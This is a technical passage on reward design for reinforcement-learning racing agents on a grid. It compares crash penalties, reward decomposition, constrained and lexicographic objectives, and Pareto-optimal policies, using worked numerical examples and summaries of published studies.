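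*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes the same danger, in which penalties make the value function overly pessimistic, so that it predicts bad outcomes everywhere. The paper's remedy is to ensure that the learner also receives enough positive rewards early in training, for instance by making it explore more. This excess pessimism cannot arise if a crash only deprives the car of the rewards it would otherwise have collected.

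On Barto-big, the largest of the three Saarland maps, Gros trained a network for 20,000 runs without noise, each beginning at the start line. The car never reached the goal, and the network learned only to avoid crashing.

Caution learned early in training does not always last. In a highway simulation in *BXRL* (2026), the car first learned to slow down and keep to the rightmost lane. Its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37 over the first million time steps and reached 0.85 by four million. The car then began to speed up and collide more often, because the reward for extra speed outweighed the penalties for the added collisions. This is only one example run, but it shows why when training stops can determine whether a policy looks cautious or aggressive.

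A reward can also encourage a car to wait. *CaRL* (2025) examined an older driving reward under which a car collected large speed rewards while it waited at a red light, with no risk of a collision. Cars trained on this reward slowed down as they approached a green light, presumably to increase their chance of having to stop for the next red.

Penalizing each time step or standing still discourages the car from waiting, but too large a penalty makes crashing better than waiting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 1 per step adds up to 100 for a car that waits forever. If the crash penalty is 50, a car that has not found the finish does better by driving into a wall. The textbook exercise avoids the whole problem by not allowing the car to stop once it has left the start line.

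### Choosing weights in practice

Many racing rewards combine several terms, and their designers usually set the weights by hand. Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021), in *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*, compared some common terms in a simulator for small-scale racing cars. All their rewards gave 1 for completing a lap and −1 for a crash. To these they added a reward for distance gained, a reward for speed along a reference line with a deduction for straying from it, or a penalty for steering. Each trained policy drove 1,000 laps among randomly placed obstacles.

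| Extra reward | Average lap in seconds | Laps completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1 | 99.8% |
| Penalty for steering | 10.2 | 97.0% |
| Distance along the line of least curvature | 9.9 | 98.3% |
| Speed along the line of least curvature | 8.8 | 94.3% |

The fastest policy was 2.3 seconds a lap faster than the one with no extra reward, but its crash rate was 5.5 percentage points higher. It is the better choice unless avoiding a crash is worth more than about 42 seconds.

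With one reward based on the centre line of the track, the policy completed 99.9% of laps and was still faster than the policy with no extra reward, so speed did not always come at the expense of safety. The paper's table lists this result under the speed reward, with laps of 9.4 seconds, but its text appears to attribute it to the distance reward, with laps of 10.0 seconds. The comparison also depends on tuning, since Evans and colleagues adjusted each weight by hand to get a high completion rate.

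The weights in a reward don't show on their own how much a collision matters. *Learning to Tune Pure Pursuit in Autonomous Racing* (2026) uses penalty weights of 10 for a collision and 0.5 for driving too slowly, and a reward weight of 1 for each newly passed waypoint. It also adds 1.8 times the car's speed to the reward on every step. If speed is in metres per second, a car travelling at 6 m/s gets 10.8 from this term in a single step, which is more than the collision penalty. How much a collision lowers the total reward therefore depends mostly on how much driving it prevents.

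Some recent designs make the crash penalty grow with speed, so a car loses less reward for scraping a wall than for hitting it hard. *Self-Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Superbike Racing in Simulation* (2026) scales its wall penalty this way and also includes a reward for progress and a term for standing still. The equivalent on the grid would be to multiply the crash penalty by the car's speed at impact, so that braking would reduce the penalty even when the car could not avoid the wall.

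Other researchers let a program choose the reward. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) generated rewards for a racing video game. Like the handmade reward for GT Sophy, an existing racing agent, these generally covered progress, collisions, track violations and overtaking. For the same game, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) starts from default weights of 1 for progress and −0.5 for collisions with opponents. In experiments on making the driving more aggressive or more timid, its method learned the weights for collisions and overtaking.

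Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, randomize the collision penalty. They draw a number between 0 and 1 and multiply it by a factor that rises with speed. With a draw of 0.5 and a speed of 10 metres per second, the penalty for hitting another vehicle is 1, equal to the reward for four waypoints. If the draw is 0.5 or more, a collision also ends the car's run, so the total loss jumps at 0.5 because the car also loses all the reward it would have collected later. If the network receives the drawn number as an input, a user can make one trained policy more cautious or more aggressive by changing that number.

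## Learning progress and crash values separately

When a designer adds the crash penalty to the progress reward, the learner receives only the total. A Q-value of 66 could then mean a slow, nearly certain finish or a quick one with a real chance of hitting a wall. Russell and Zimdars's Q-decomposition avoids this ambiguity by keeping the two rewards separate during learning.

### One learner for each reward

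On the racetrack, one learner would receive the progress reward and another the crash penalty. On every move, the learners would send the arbitrator their Q-values for the nine accelerations, Q₁ for progress and Q₂ for crashes, and the arbitrator would pick the acceleration with the largest Q₁ + Q₂.

Take the earlier example of a car that must brake or hit a wall, and that reaches a state worth 80 if braking works. Suppose those 80 points consist of 85 in expected progress minus 5 in expected crash penalties. With the same noise, discount factor and crash penalty as before,

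Q₁(brake) = 0.9 × 0.99 × 85 ≈ 75.7

Q₂(brake) = −0.9 × 0.99 × 5 − 0.1 × 50 ≈ −9.5

The progress and crash values add up to about 66, the same as for a single learner. They match when both learners use the same discount factor and evaluate the same policy, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

Adding the two learners' values for each action uses information that would be lost if each learner output only its best action. Suppose the progress values for accelerating, coasting and braking are 10, 9 and 0, and the crash values are −8, −2 and 0. Accelerating has the highest progress value and braking has the highest crash value, but coasting has the largest sum, 7.

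Russell and Zimdars illustrated the method in two domains. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, list these as racing and scheduling.

### Two ways to update the values

A Q-value depends on what the car does after the current move, and the two standard update rules handle this differently. *Sarsa* is named after the sequence it uses: state, action, reward, state, action. If the car takes action *a* in state *s*, reaches state *s*′ and then takes the arbitrator's next choice *a*′, learner *i* makes the update

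Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α[rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

Here rᵢ is that learner's own reward, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. *Q-learning* replaces the arbitrator's choice with the learner's own favourite:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α[rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, ·) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

The term max Qᵢ(s′, ·) is the largest of learner *i*'s nine values in the new state. Each learner's values are therefore correct only if that learner controls every later move, which it does not.

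Russell and Zimdars found that the learners reach the best overall policy if each uses Sarsa, but drive worse if each uses Q-learning. The separate Sarsa updates add up to an ordinary Sarsa update on the combined reward, because the learners' rewards sum to the total reward and their values for the next action *a*′ sum to its total value. Ordinary Sarsa finds the best policy if it keeps a table of Q-values and the car keeps trying every action while gradually reducing its random moves to zero.

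With Q-learning, the sum combines the largest progress value with the largest crash value. These may belong to different accelerations, but the car can choose only one. No single acceleration can have a higher total than the two maxima added together, so the sum is too high wherever the learners favour different accelerations.

### Driving fast or slowly

Suppose a car can drive slowly or fast. Driving slowly is worth 4 in progress and carries no crash risk. Driving fast earns nothing immediately but leads to a second choice. Future progress and crashes are not discounted.

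| Choice after driving fast | Progress value | Crash value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10 | −7.5 | 2.5 |
| Brake | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An expected crash penalty of 7.5 could come from a 15% chance of a penalty of 50. The arbitrator continues because the net value, 2.5, is greater than 0.

Sarsa learners use that choice to estimate the value of driving fast, so the progress value is 10, the crash value is −7.5 and the sum is 2.5. Driving slowly is worth 4, so the car correctly drives slowly.

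Each separate Q-learner calculates the value of driving fast from its own best next action. For the progress learner, that action is continuing, worth 10, and for the crash learner it is braking, worth 0. Driving fast therefore appears to be worth 10, so the car drives fast. At the second choice, the arbitrator compares 2.5 for continuing with 0 for braking and continues, so the car gets 2.5 when driving slowly would have earned it 4. More training doesn't help, since 10 is the value that Q-learning converges to. The car would make the same mistake if driving slowly were worth anything between 2.5 and 10.

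The arbitrator's later choice to continue or brake determines which learner's value is wrong. In this case it continues, so the progress value is correct and the crash value omits a risk the car later takes. If continuing had an expected crash penalty of 12, the arbitrator would brake, so the crash value of 0 would be correct and the progress value of 10 would include progress the car never makes.

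With Gros's rewards, the progress learner already has a reason to avoid walls, because a car that crashes can't finish. The crash learner's values would be further off. It receives only penalties, so its ideal policy is to stop as soon as possible and never move again. Q-learning would compute the value of each move as if the car followed this policy afterward, which would leave out the risk from every later bend.

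### A car that parks

Separate Q-learning can also make a car too cautious. Suppose a car is allowed to stand still and has stopped just before a tight bend. The progress value of driving on is 80. Even the safest way round carries a 10% chance of a crash, so with a penalty of 50 the crash value is −5. Driving on therefore scores 75.

Waiting for one move scores higher than driving on. Its progress value is 0.99 × 80, or 79.2, because the progress learner's value is calculated as if the car will drive on at the next move. Its crash value is 0, because the crash learner's value is calculated as if the car will stay parked. The sum is 79.2, so the car waits. It faces the same choice on every later move, so it never drives on and earns nothing. With these numbers, any bend with a crash risk above 1.6% would stop the car.

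Laroche and colleagues call such states *attractors* and show that adding random moves does not solve the problem. A low enough discount factor can, because it makes rewards lose more value when they are delayed. For tasks without penalties in which the next move can undo the last, they prove that a discount factor of at most 1/(*n* − 1) rules out attractors, where *n* is the number of actions. Nine accelerations would give 1/8, but the proof doesn't cover the racetrack, which has crash penalties and a car that cannot simply undo a move.

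Laroche and colleagues tested the methods on a simplified Ms. Pac-Man game, with a learner for each fruit (worth 1) and each ghost (a penalty of 10). Separate Q-learning gave the best results of all at a discount factor of 0.4 but did very badly at 0.9. When the learners instead used the arbitrator's best action, they came close to the top score at 0.9 and did better than separate Q-learning once the experimenters added noise to the rewards. A short horizon does little harm in that game because heading for the nearest fruit is a decent policy. On the racetrack, a short horizon would be useless because a distant finish would be worth almost nothing.

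A mixture also did very well in that game, even with a high discount factor. The ghost learners used their own best action and the fruit learners used the arbitrator's. The equivalent on the racetrack would fail in the example above, where driving fast would still score 10 for progress and 0 for crashes. The difference is probably that Pac-Man can step away from a ghost at the last moment, but a fast car cannot avoid a wall that late.

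### Random moves during training

Sarsa's crash values overstate how dangerous the car will be once it stops exploring, because they account for the random moves it makes during training. Suppose a car in a narrow corridor must brake now, and only one of the nine accelerations will save it. With noise of 0.1, a policy that always brakes crashes 10% of the time. If the car picks a random acceleration on 10% of its moves, the crash chance rises to 18% and the expected penalty from 5 to 9.

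In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues avoid this with a third update rule. In the new state, every learner uses the action with the largest summed Q-value, whatever the car does next. They prove that this rule converges to the best policy and to the correct value for each reward when the values are stored in a table. Laroche and colleagues had already shown that the sum of these updates is ordinary Q-learning on the combined reward, provided every learner has access to the full state. In the worked example, this rule gives 2.5 for driving fast, as Sarsa does.

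Juozapaitis and colleagues compared all three rules on a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. The third rule and Sarsa both found the best policy, and their values for each reward were nearly exact, so the effect of random moves was small there. The separate Q-learners did not find the best policy. One cell below a treasure worth 15, their agent pushed against a wall until the run timed out. Taking the treasure would have ended the run, and the gold learner's value for staying was calculated as if the agent would collect gold first. In a simulated moon landing, the lander trained with separate Q-learning crashed itself early, apparently to avoid further penalties for fuel, speed and instability.

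*Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 paper, notes that splitting the reward still often works well in practice despite the missing guarantee. But the conditions that cause trouble, a high discount factor and conflicting rewards, are both normal on the racetrack.

### Finding out why the car braked

Juozapaitis and colleagues give the example of a car in a racing game that swerves either to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle. A single Q-value cannot show which reason led to the swerve. With a separate value for each reward, a researcher can subtract the rejected action's values from the chosen action's and see how much each reward contributed to the choice.

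For the car that must brake or crash, braking has a progress value of 75.7 and a crash value of −9.5, while accelerating has values of 0 and −50. Braking is better by 75.7 for progress and 40.5 for crashes, so about two-thirds of the preference comes from the progress reward. The car is still braking to avoid a wall, but most of the difference appears under progress because hitting the wall would also end its chance of finishing. If a crash sent the car back to the start instead, the preference would be split quite differently.

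A full list of differences is hard to read when there are many rewards, so Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Suppose braking is better than accelerating by 12 for crashes and 1 for fuel, and worse by 6 for the finish and 2 for time. The disadvantages total 8, so the crash advantage is enough on its own. The explanation would include only the crash advantage and the largest disadvantage, the finish, and leave out fuel and time.

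The method can also reveal flaws in the reward. In the moon-landing task, extra rewards for low speed and for getting closer to the pad determined nearly every decision, even close to the ground, where the crash penalty should have mattered most. The same could happen on a racetrack with a large reward for distance.

In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) use separate values to fix problems in training as well as to explain decisions. Several of them also worked on the racing agent GT Sophy, but they tested this method on standard simulated tasks. They measure a reward's influence by how much the preferred change in action would differ without it. For a two-legged robot on an obstacle course, the penalty for falling had the most influence early in training, and the robot learned to stand still. Gradually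 raising that penalty's weight from 0.01 to 1 produced more forward movement early on. Severe penalties similarly stopped some of Gros's networks from learning, so a gradual increase might help on the racetrack too.

Separate values are also easier to check. A correct crash value is never above zero, but MacGlashan and colleagues found learned crash values that drifted above it, an error that a single total would have hidden. If the crash penalty is 50 and future rewards are not discounted, a crash value of −5 means an estimated crash probability of 10%, which a researcher can compare with the crash rate in test runs.

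To provide this extra information, a network has to learn several predictions instead of one. The simplest version of the method did clearly worse than the ordinary algorithm across eight tasks. After two changes to the training procedure, it did slightly better on average. The values also apply only to the current policy, so doubling the crash values shows how that policy would score under a penalty of 100, but not how the car would drive after retraining.

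*DriveZero* (2026) applies the idea to a simulated driver. It splits the reward into eight parts and learns a value for each, to improve the value estimates and diagnose problems, while the policy still maximises the total. Six of the parts come from multiplying scores for driving quality, and a product has no natural division into a sum. For example, if two scores of 0.5 give a reward of 0.25, that reward could be divided between them in many ways. *DriveZero* uses a fixed rule based on the shortfall in each score, so the explanation depends partly on that rule. *TalkToAgent* (2025) automates the split by asking a language model to rewrite a reward function's code to return each named component separately.

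### Smaller tables

Separate learners can need much less memory than a single learner when each reward depends on only part of the state. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) uses the example of a rabbit that looks for food and avoids a wolf on a grid of 25 cells. A single learner would have to handle 25³ = 15,625 combinations of positions, while a food learner and a wolf learner would each handle 25² = 625.

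On the basic racetrack, both learners need the car's position and velocity, so splitting the reward doubles the number of Q-values. For a track with 9,115 reachable states and nine actions, the total rises from 82,035 to 164,070.

In a version with fuel, the crash learner could perhaps leave out the fuel level. With 20 fuel levels, this would shrink its table by up to a factor of 20, but the guarantee would no longer hold. The arbitrator might drive gently when the tank is nearly empty and fast when it is full, and a crash learner without the fuel level would average its values over the two cases. Laroche and colleagues saw this effect in their Pac-Man game, where ghost learners that did not observe the fruit could not predict the arbitrator's moves well and became too cautious.

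### When the scales do not match

Adding the progress and crash Q-values makes sense only if a point of progress is worth as much as a point of crash penalty. In the worked example, multiplying the crash values by anything below 0.8 makes driving fast the better choice, even with Sarsa. Q-decomposition still requires someone to choose a weighting, and it will optimise for that weighting even if it is a bad one.

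Simpkins and Isbell tested this with the rabbit by multiplying the wolf learner's rewards by 10, as if another programmer had written it on a different scale. The Sarsa version then settled at a lower score. Their alternative is an arbitrator that uses a separate reward for the rabbit's overall success to learn which learner to follow in each state. Its score did not fall when the scales differed. But the designer has to write that extra reward, and so must still decide how much a crash matters. Such an arbitrator also always takes the action that one learner rates highest, so it could not choose to coast in the earlier example.

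Simpkins and Isbell cite a proof, based on Arrow's theorem about voting, that no arbitration rule can satisfy five reasonable conditions at once when there are three or more actions. One condition is that rescaling a learner's values should not change the decision, and another is that no single learner should always determine the decision.

Szőke (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control*, adjusts the balance between rewards during training so that a dominant reward does not outweigh safety. In safety-critical tasks, the method did better than several standard algorithms, including some designed for safe learning. However, a larger weight does not give safety strict priority. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a less important reward can override a more important one if its scale is large enough.

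## Setting a crash limit or a priority instead of a weight

A designer may know what crash rate is too high without knowing how many moves a crash is worth. The designer can then set a *crash limit* and look for the fastest policy within it, or rank the objectives so that speed matters only when two policies are equally safe. A *safety filter* blocks dangerous accelerations before the car makes them.

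The main experiments on these methods use problems similar to the racetrack grid rather than the grid itself. The closest is a circuit in *Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm for constrained MDP* (2019). The car has a position, a velocity and a direction, but it moves continuously instead of from cell to cell. It earns 1,250 points for a full lap and loses 200 for a collision. Most of the grid worlds in this research have no momentum, so the agent can turn away from an obstacle at the last moment.

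### The Pareto front

The designer keeps the objectives separate by giving each move a vector of costs instead of a single number. An ordinary move has cost (1, 0), and a move into a wall has cost (1, 1). Adding these vectors up over each run and averaging over many runs gives a policy π's expected number of steps, T(π), and its crash rate, p(π). One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates.

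Suppose a track allows only three policies, and each takes the same number of steps whether a run ends at the finish or in a wall. A *weighted sum* gives each policy the score

T(π) + w × p(π)

where *w* is the crash penalty in moves and a lower score is better.

| Policy | Steps | Crash rate | Score, w = 60 | Score, w = 80 | Score, w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 12 | 10% | 18.0 | 20.0 | 22.0 |
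| Middle | 16 | 6% | 19.6 | 20.8 | 22.0 |
| Slow | 20 | 0% | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

None of the three policies dominates another, but no weight makes the middle one the best. It beats the fast policy only if *w* is above 100 and the slow one only if *w* is below 67. On a graph of steps against crash rate, the straight line from the fast policy to the slow one passes through 16 steps and 5%. The middle policy is on the worse side of that line, and a weighted sum never selects a policy there.

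This applies to a plain sum of steps and crashes. Discounting gives moves unequal weight, so the middle policy can sometimes be the best. With a goal reward of 100 and a discount factor of 0.9, it is narrowly the best for crash penalties between about 467 and 473, a range that a designer would be unlikely to find by accident.

Small changes in a weight can also have large effects. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) planned routes for a simulated vehicle that could go through a narrow slit or take a longer way round. Raising the weight on safety from 14 to 16 increased the chance of arriving safely from 46% to 47%, but raising it further to 20 increased the chance to 96%.

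One response is to train for many weights and let the user choose among the results. Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, did this for a truck in a highway simulator. Their reward vector has separate entries for safety, energy and the driver's time, all in euros. A single network takes the weights as an input, so a user can change how the truck drives without retraining the network. They tested 500 sets of weights at each of three traffic densities. In all three, the cheapest policy cost 0.0012 euros per metre, which matches the calculated optimum for driving at a constant speed.

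They plotted only policies with no collisions, because a trip cut short by an early collision looks cheap. But they tested each set of weights on just five runs, and a policy that crashes on 10% of runs has a 59% chance of completing five without a crash. The method also relies on weighted sums, so it is not designed to find a policy like the middle one in the example.

### The fastest policy within a limit

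The constrained problem is to

minimise T(π) subject to p(π) ≤ α

where α is the crash limit. With a limit of 7%, the fast policy is out, and the middle policy is the best single choice at 16 steps.

Choosing at random between the fast and slow policies before each run does better than the middle policy. If the car uses the fast policy in 70% of runs and the slow one in the rest, its crash rate is 0.7 × 10%, or exactly 7%. It averages 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 20 = 14.4 steps over all runs and 14.6 over the runs that finish, well below the middle policy's 16. With the fast policy in 60% of runs, the car averages 15.2 steps and crashes in 6% of runs, so this mixture dominates the middle policy.

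*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) proves a general result that explains why mixing helps. When plotted, the results of all policies, including random ones, form a shape with flat sides. Its corners belong to deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state. With two objectives, the Pareto front is a chain of straight lines between corners, and policies that randomise give the points along those lines. The policies at neighbouring corners almost always differ in their action for just one state. A car could therefore get results between two corners by randomising at a single position and velocity, instead of choosing a whole policy at the start.

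*Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) computed a policy for a 25 by 25 grid with 45 obstacles and a limit on collisions. At one limit, the policy appeared to choose randomly between two strategies.

Randomising is acceptable when the limit applies to the average over many runs and it does not matter which runs take the risk. This might be true of a simulation or a fleet of cheap robots. Randomising is harder to accept when each run matters individually. Every run has a 7% chance of a crash before the random choice, but afterwards 70% of runs have a 10% chance. A passenger who knew they were on one of those runs would have good reason to object. If every run has to stay within 7%, the designer needs a method that can find the middle policy.

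### Adjusting the penalty until the limit holds

A common way to solve the constrained problem is to treat the crash penalty as unknown and adjust it during training. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, start from the *Lagrangian*, a standard device for turning a limit into a penalty. On the racetrack, it would be

L(λ, π) = −T(π) − λ[p(π) − α]

The policy maximises L, while the *multiplier* λ, which acts as the crash penalty, changes after each round of training:

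λ ← max{0, λ + η[p(π) − α]}

The penalty rises when the car crashes more often than the limit permits and falls, but never below zero, when it crashes less often. The step size η sets how fast the penalty changes. The penalty has to change more slowly than the policy so that the policy has time to respond.

With a limit of 7% and a step size of 100, the penalty rises by 3 after each round with the fast policy and falls by 7 after each round with the slow one. The fast policy is best below a penalty of 80 and the slow one above it, so the penalty hovers around 80. The rises and falls cancel when training uses the fast policy in 70% of rounds. Averaged over those rounds and the slow ones, the car crashes 7% of the time, exactly the limit, and takes 14.4 steps. But if the programmer keeps only the latest policy when training stops, the car will either crash 10% of the time or take 20 steps.

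Schmid and colleagues avoid this problem by narrowing the multiplier's range from both sides and then mixing the policies found at the two ends. With shrinking step sizes, a policy that can randomise may also settle on the right mixture during training. Tessler and colleagues prove that their method converges to a policy within the limit, assuming that training cannot get stuck at one that exceeds it.

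The method was tested on a grid where a rover has to reach a goal without hitting rocks, and shorter routes pass more of them. The rover sometimes moves in a random direction, but it has no momentum. With failure limits of 1% and 50%, the method learned faster and more steadily than direct optimisation of the Lagrangian.

Their tests on six simulated robots show why a fixed penalty is a poor substitute for a limit. The robots had to keep their average motor torque below 25%. A fixed penalty weight of 0.1 left the swimmer at 32.8%, while the same weight held the half-cheetah to 13.9% but reduced its reward to almost nothing. Gros's best penalties likewise differed between Barto-small and the ring. With the adjusted penalty, the swimmer ended at 24% and the half-cheetah at 26.7%, and the half-cheetah's reward rose to 1,547. Three of the six robots still ended slightly above the limit.

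An older method also searches for the weight but starts from the safest policy. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) tested it on a 6 by 6 grid where the agent slipped on 21% of its moves. The search gradually gave more weight to value and stopped at a policy with 11 unsafe states, the same number as the safest policy. The policy with the highest value had 13.

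Discounting can weaken a crash limit because later crashes count less. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* limits the discounted probability of a collision, with a discount factor of 0.99. If every crash happened on the 60th move, a discounted limit of 7% would permit a true crash rate of 12.7%. Tessler and colleagues use discounted penalties to train the policy, but they adjust the multiplier using the original, undiscounted constraint.

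### Runs that give up

A limit can also encourage deliberate crashes if the average number of steps includes runs that end in a wall. Suppose the slow policy is the only way to finish and the car can crash on its first move. Under a 7% limit, the car could crash at once in 7% of runs and drive normally in the rest. Its average would fall from 20 steps to 18.7, although no successful run would be faster.

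Schmid and colleagues observed this behaviour in their simulated vehicle, which had to reach a target with a probability of at least 60%. Under the standard objective, the vehicle hardly moved in many of its failed runs. They changed the objective to count only the cost of successful runs. This required adding the cost so far to the state, because the planner needs a run's total cost when the run ends. On a racetrack, the equivalent would be adding the number of moves so far.

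They compared the two objectives on four maps using *dynamic programming*, which, like value iteration, computes a policy from a known model. They also trained a reinforcement learning policy on the new objective. The table gives the average cost of the runs that reached the target, where a run's cost is the sum of the speeds the vehicle chose.

| Map | Standard objective, planned | New objective, planned | New objective, learned |
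|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 15.30 |
| Slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 16.30 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 14.45 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 9.31 |

The new objective lowered the planner's cost on all four maps, by 24% on the map with scattered balls. The learned policy had a lower cost than the planned one only on the simple map, and on the slit map it never learned to use the shortcut. Learning took between 91 and 132 minutes, while the planner took 80 to 110 seconds for each multiplier it tried.

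Schmid and colleagues suggest that the learned routes were cautious because training started from a very safe policy and then relaxed it. Their vehicle learned to reach the target despite starting with a severe penalty, which prevented some of Gros's networks from doing so. However, they first trained the vehicle from random positions.

The comparison favours planning partly because the problem is small. The state contains only a position and the accumulated cost, and the vehicle has no momentum because it can choose a new speed and heading at every step. Planning takes exponentially more computation as the state gains quantities, but a racetrack grid is usually small enough that planning can be used to measure how far a learned policy is from the best one.

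### Safety first, speed second

A *lexicographic* ordering ranks objectives as a dictionary ranks words, looking at the second letter only when the first letters match. Policy π is better than π′ if

p(π) < p(π′), or p(π) = p(π′) and T(π) < T(π′)

In the three-policy example, this selects the slow policy. Unlike a weighted sum, this order does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

If the car can stand still, however, the safest policy is never to start, so the first objective must be the chance of reaching the finish. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) makes the same choice for problems where failure carries an infinite penalty and no policy is certain to avoid it. Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues add speed as the second objective in *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (2023). Their method finds the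 policies with the best chance of reaching the target, then picks the one that takes the fewest expected steps when it succeeds. They tested it on frozen lake, a slippery grid with holes but no momentum.

Strict priority can make a car extremely slow. As *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out, such an ordering ranks the smallest gain in the first objective above any gain in the second. A car would take 2,000 moves instead of 20 to reduce its crash rate from 0.10% to 0.09%. This matters on a noisy track, where a little more braking room nearly always removes a little more risk. During learning, two estimated crash rates are also almost never exactly equal, so speed might never affect the choice.

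A *thresholded* ordering avoids this by treating all policies within the crash limit as equally safe and choosing the fastest of them. At a limit of 7%, it would pick the middle policy. It solves the constrained problem when applied to whole policies, but most learning algorithms choose one action at a time.

### How noise defeats a limit applied at every state

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, use a small task called Space Traders to show what can go wrong. A ship has to deliver goods to another planet and return home, with three routes to choose from in each direction. The best policy is the fastest one that has at least an 88% chance of completing the trip.

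| Route | Outward: success, average time | Return: success, average time |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100%, 12 | 100%, 10 |
| Direct | 90%, 5.5 | 90%, 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85%, 0 | 85%, 0 |

The best single policy is to go out by the direct route and return by the indirect one. It succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 time units on average.

A learner that stores a Q-value for each objective and applies the threshold at every state does not find this policy. At the far planet, it rules out the teleporter, whose 85% success rate is below the threshold. The direct and indirect routes both pass, and it takes the direct one because it is faster. The return trip now fails 10% of the time, and a risky route out would bring the overall success rate below 88%, so the learner takes the indirect route out. Its policy also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9 time units, so the best policy dominates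 it.

The same could happen on a racetrack with two bends and a 7% crash limit. The learner would accept a 6% risk at the second bend because that is within the limit, so it would have to take the first bend with almost no risk. If taking a risk saves more time at the first bend, the car would take its risk in the wrong place.

More information about the current run doesn't solve the problem, because the crash rate also depends on what happens in runs that go differently. Vamplew and colleagues illustrate this with an example from earlier planning research, in which chance leads to one situation 20% of the time and another 80%, and the plan must succeed at least 60% of the time overall. In the rarer situation, the best plan takes a low-cost option that succeeds only half the time, because a 75% success rate in the common situation brings the overall rate to 70%. On the racetrack, a failed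 acceleration can likewise lead to a rare state, where the best policy may take a risk that a limit applied to that state alone would forbid.

A weighted sum can't find the best single policy in Space Traders because, as with the middle policy on the track, a mixture of other policies beats it on both objectives. If the ship teleports out on 65% of trips, takes the indirect route out on the rest and always returns by the indirect route, it succeeds 90.25% of the time and takes 13.2 time units on average.

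Vamplew and colleagues suggest searching over whole policies or keeping several possible value vectors for each state. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) tested learning methods on altered versions of the task, to show that a method that solves the original can fail after small changes to the environment or rewards. The multiplier method measures crashes over whole runs, so it does not misjudge risk in this way. But its penalised reward is still a weighted sum for any fixed multiplier, so it tends towards a mixture of policies instead of the best single one.

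### What tiered rewards guarantee

A designer who has no particular crash rate in mind can at least avoid rewards that produce dominated policies. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Tiered Reward*, give a simple condition for tasks that end at a goal or an obstacle:

r(obstacle) < r / (1 − γ) < r(goal)

Here r is the reward for each ordinary move, and the middle term is the total discounted reward for wandering forever. A crash must be worse than wandering, and reaching the goal must be better.

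Under this condition, the policy with the highest expected return is Pareto-optimal. This means that no other policy is at least as likely at every moment to have reached the goal and at least as likely to have avoided the obstacles, while being more likely at some moment to have done one of these. The designer does not need to know how the car moves or how slippery the road is. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues sampled 1,000 rewards for a small grid with lava, requiring only that lava be worse than an ordinary cell and the goal better. Of these, 90.5% led to dominated policies.

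The condition also rules out step costs that make crashing better than waiting, but it does not control the crash rate. Gros's rewards of 100, 0 and −50 satisfy it for every discount factor between 0 and 1, but lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 makes far more crash risk worth taking, as the earlier comparison of an aggressive and a cautious policy showed. Both settings lead to Pareto-optimal policies, though these policies may lie far apart on the front.

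Zhou and colleagues also divide ordinary states into more tiers, such as stages on the way to the goal, which often sped up learning on grids without momentum. With a discount factor of 0.99, each tier's penalty must be more than 100 times that of the tier above it. When Zhou and colleagues scaled such rewards for a neural network, the rewards for the best tiers became almost identical, and on one map using more than five tiers slowed learning.

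### Scoring a run by its worst moment

Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, replace the sum of rewards with the most extreme values in a run. Let *r* be positive only at the goal, and let *q* be a safety margin that is positive only away from hazards. A run's value is

min{largest r during the run, smallest q during the run}

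This value is positive only if the agent reaches the goal and never touches a hazard, including after it arrives. Extra speed cannot make up for a crash, and the designer does not have to choose a crash penalty. But the formula has no term for time, so it does not favor reaching the goal in 12 steps over reaching it in 20.

Requiring the car to stay safe after reaching the goal would make no difference in the version that Gros and colleagues use, where a car can no longer crash once it arrives, but it would matter if the car had to keep driving past the finish. Sharpless and colleagues show this problem on a grid where the agent drifts upward at a constant rate and can only steer. An agent trained to avoid hazards on the way to the goal sometimes arrived at a place where a later collision was unavoidable. Their method prevents this by first learning how safe the agent can remain from each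 state, then giving full credit for reaching the goal only where the agent can stay safe.

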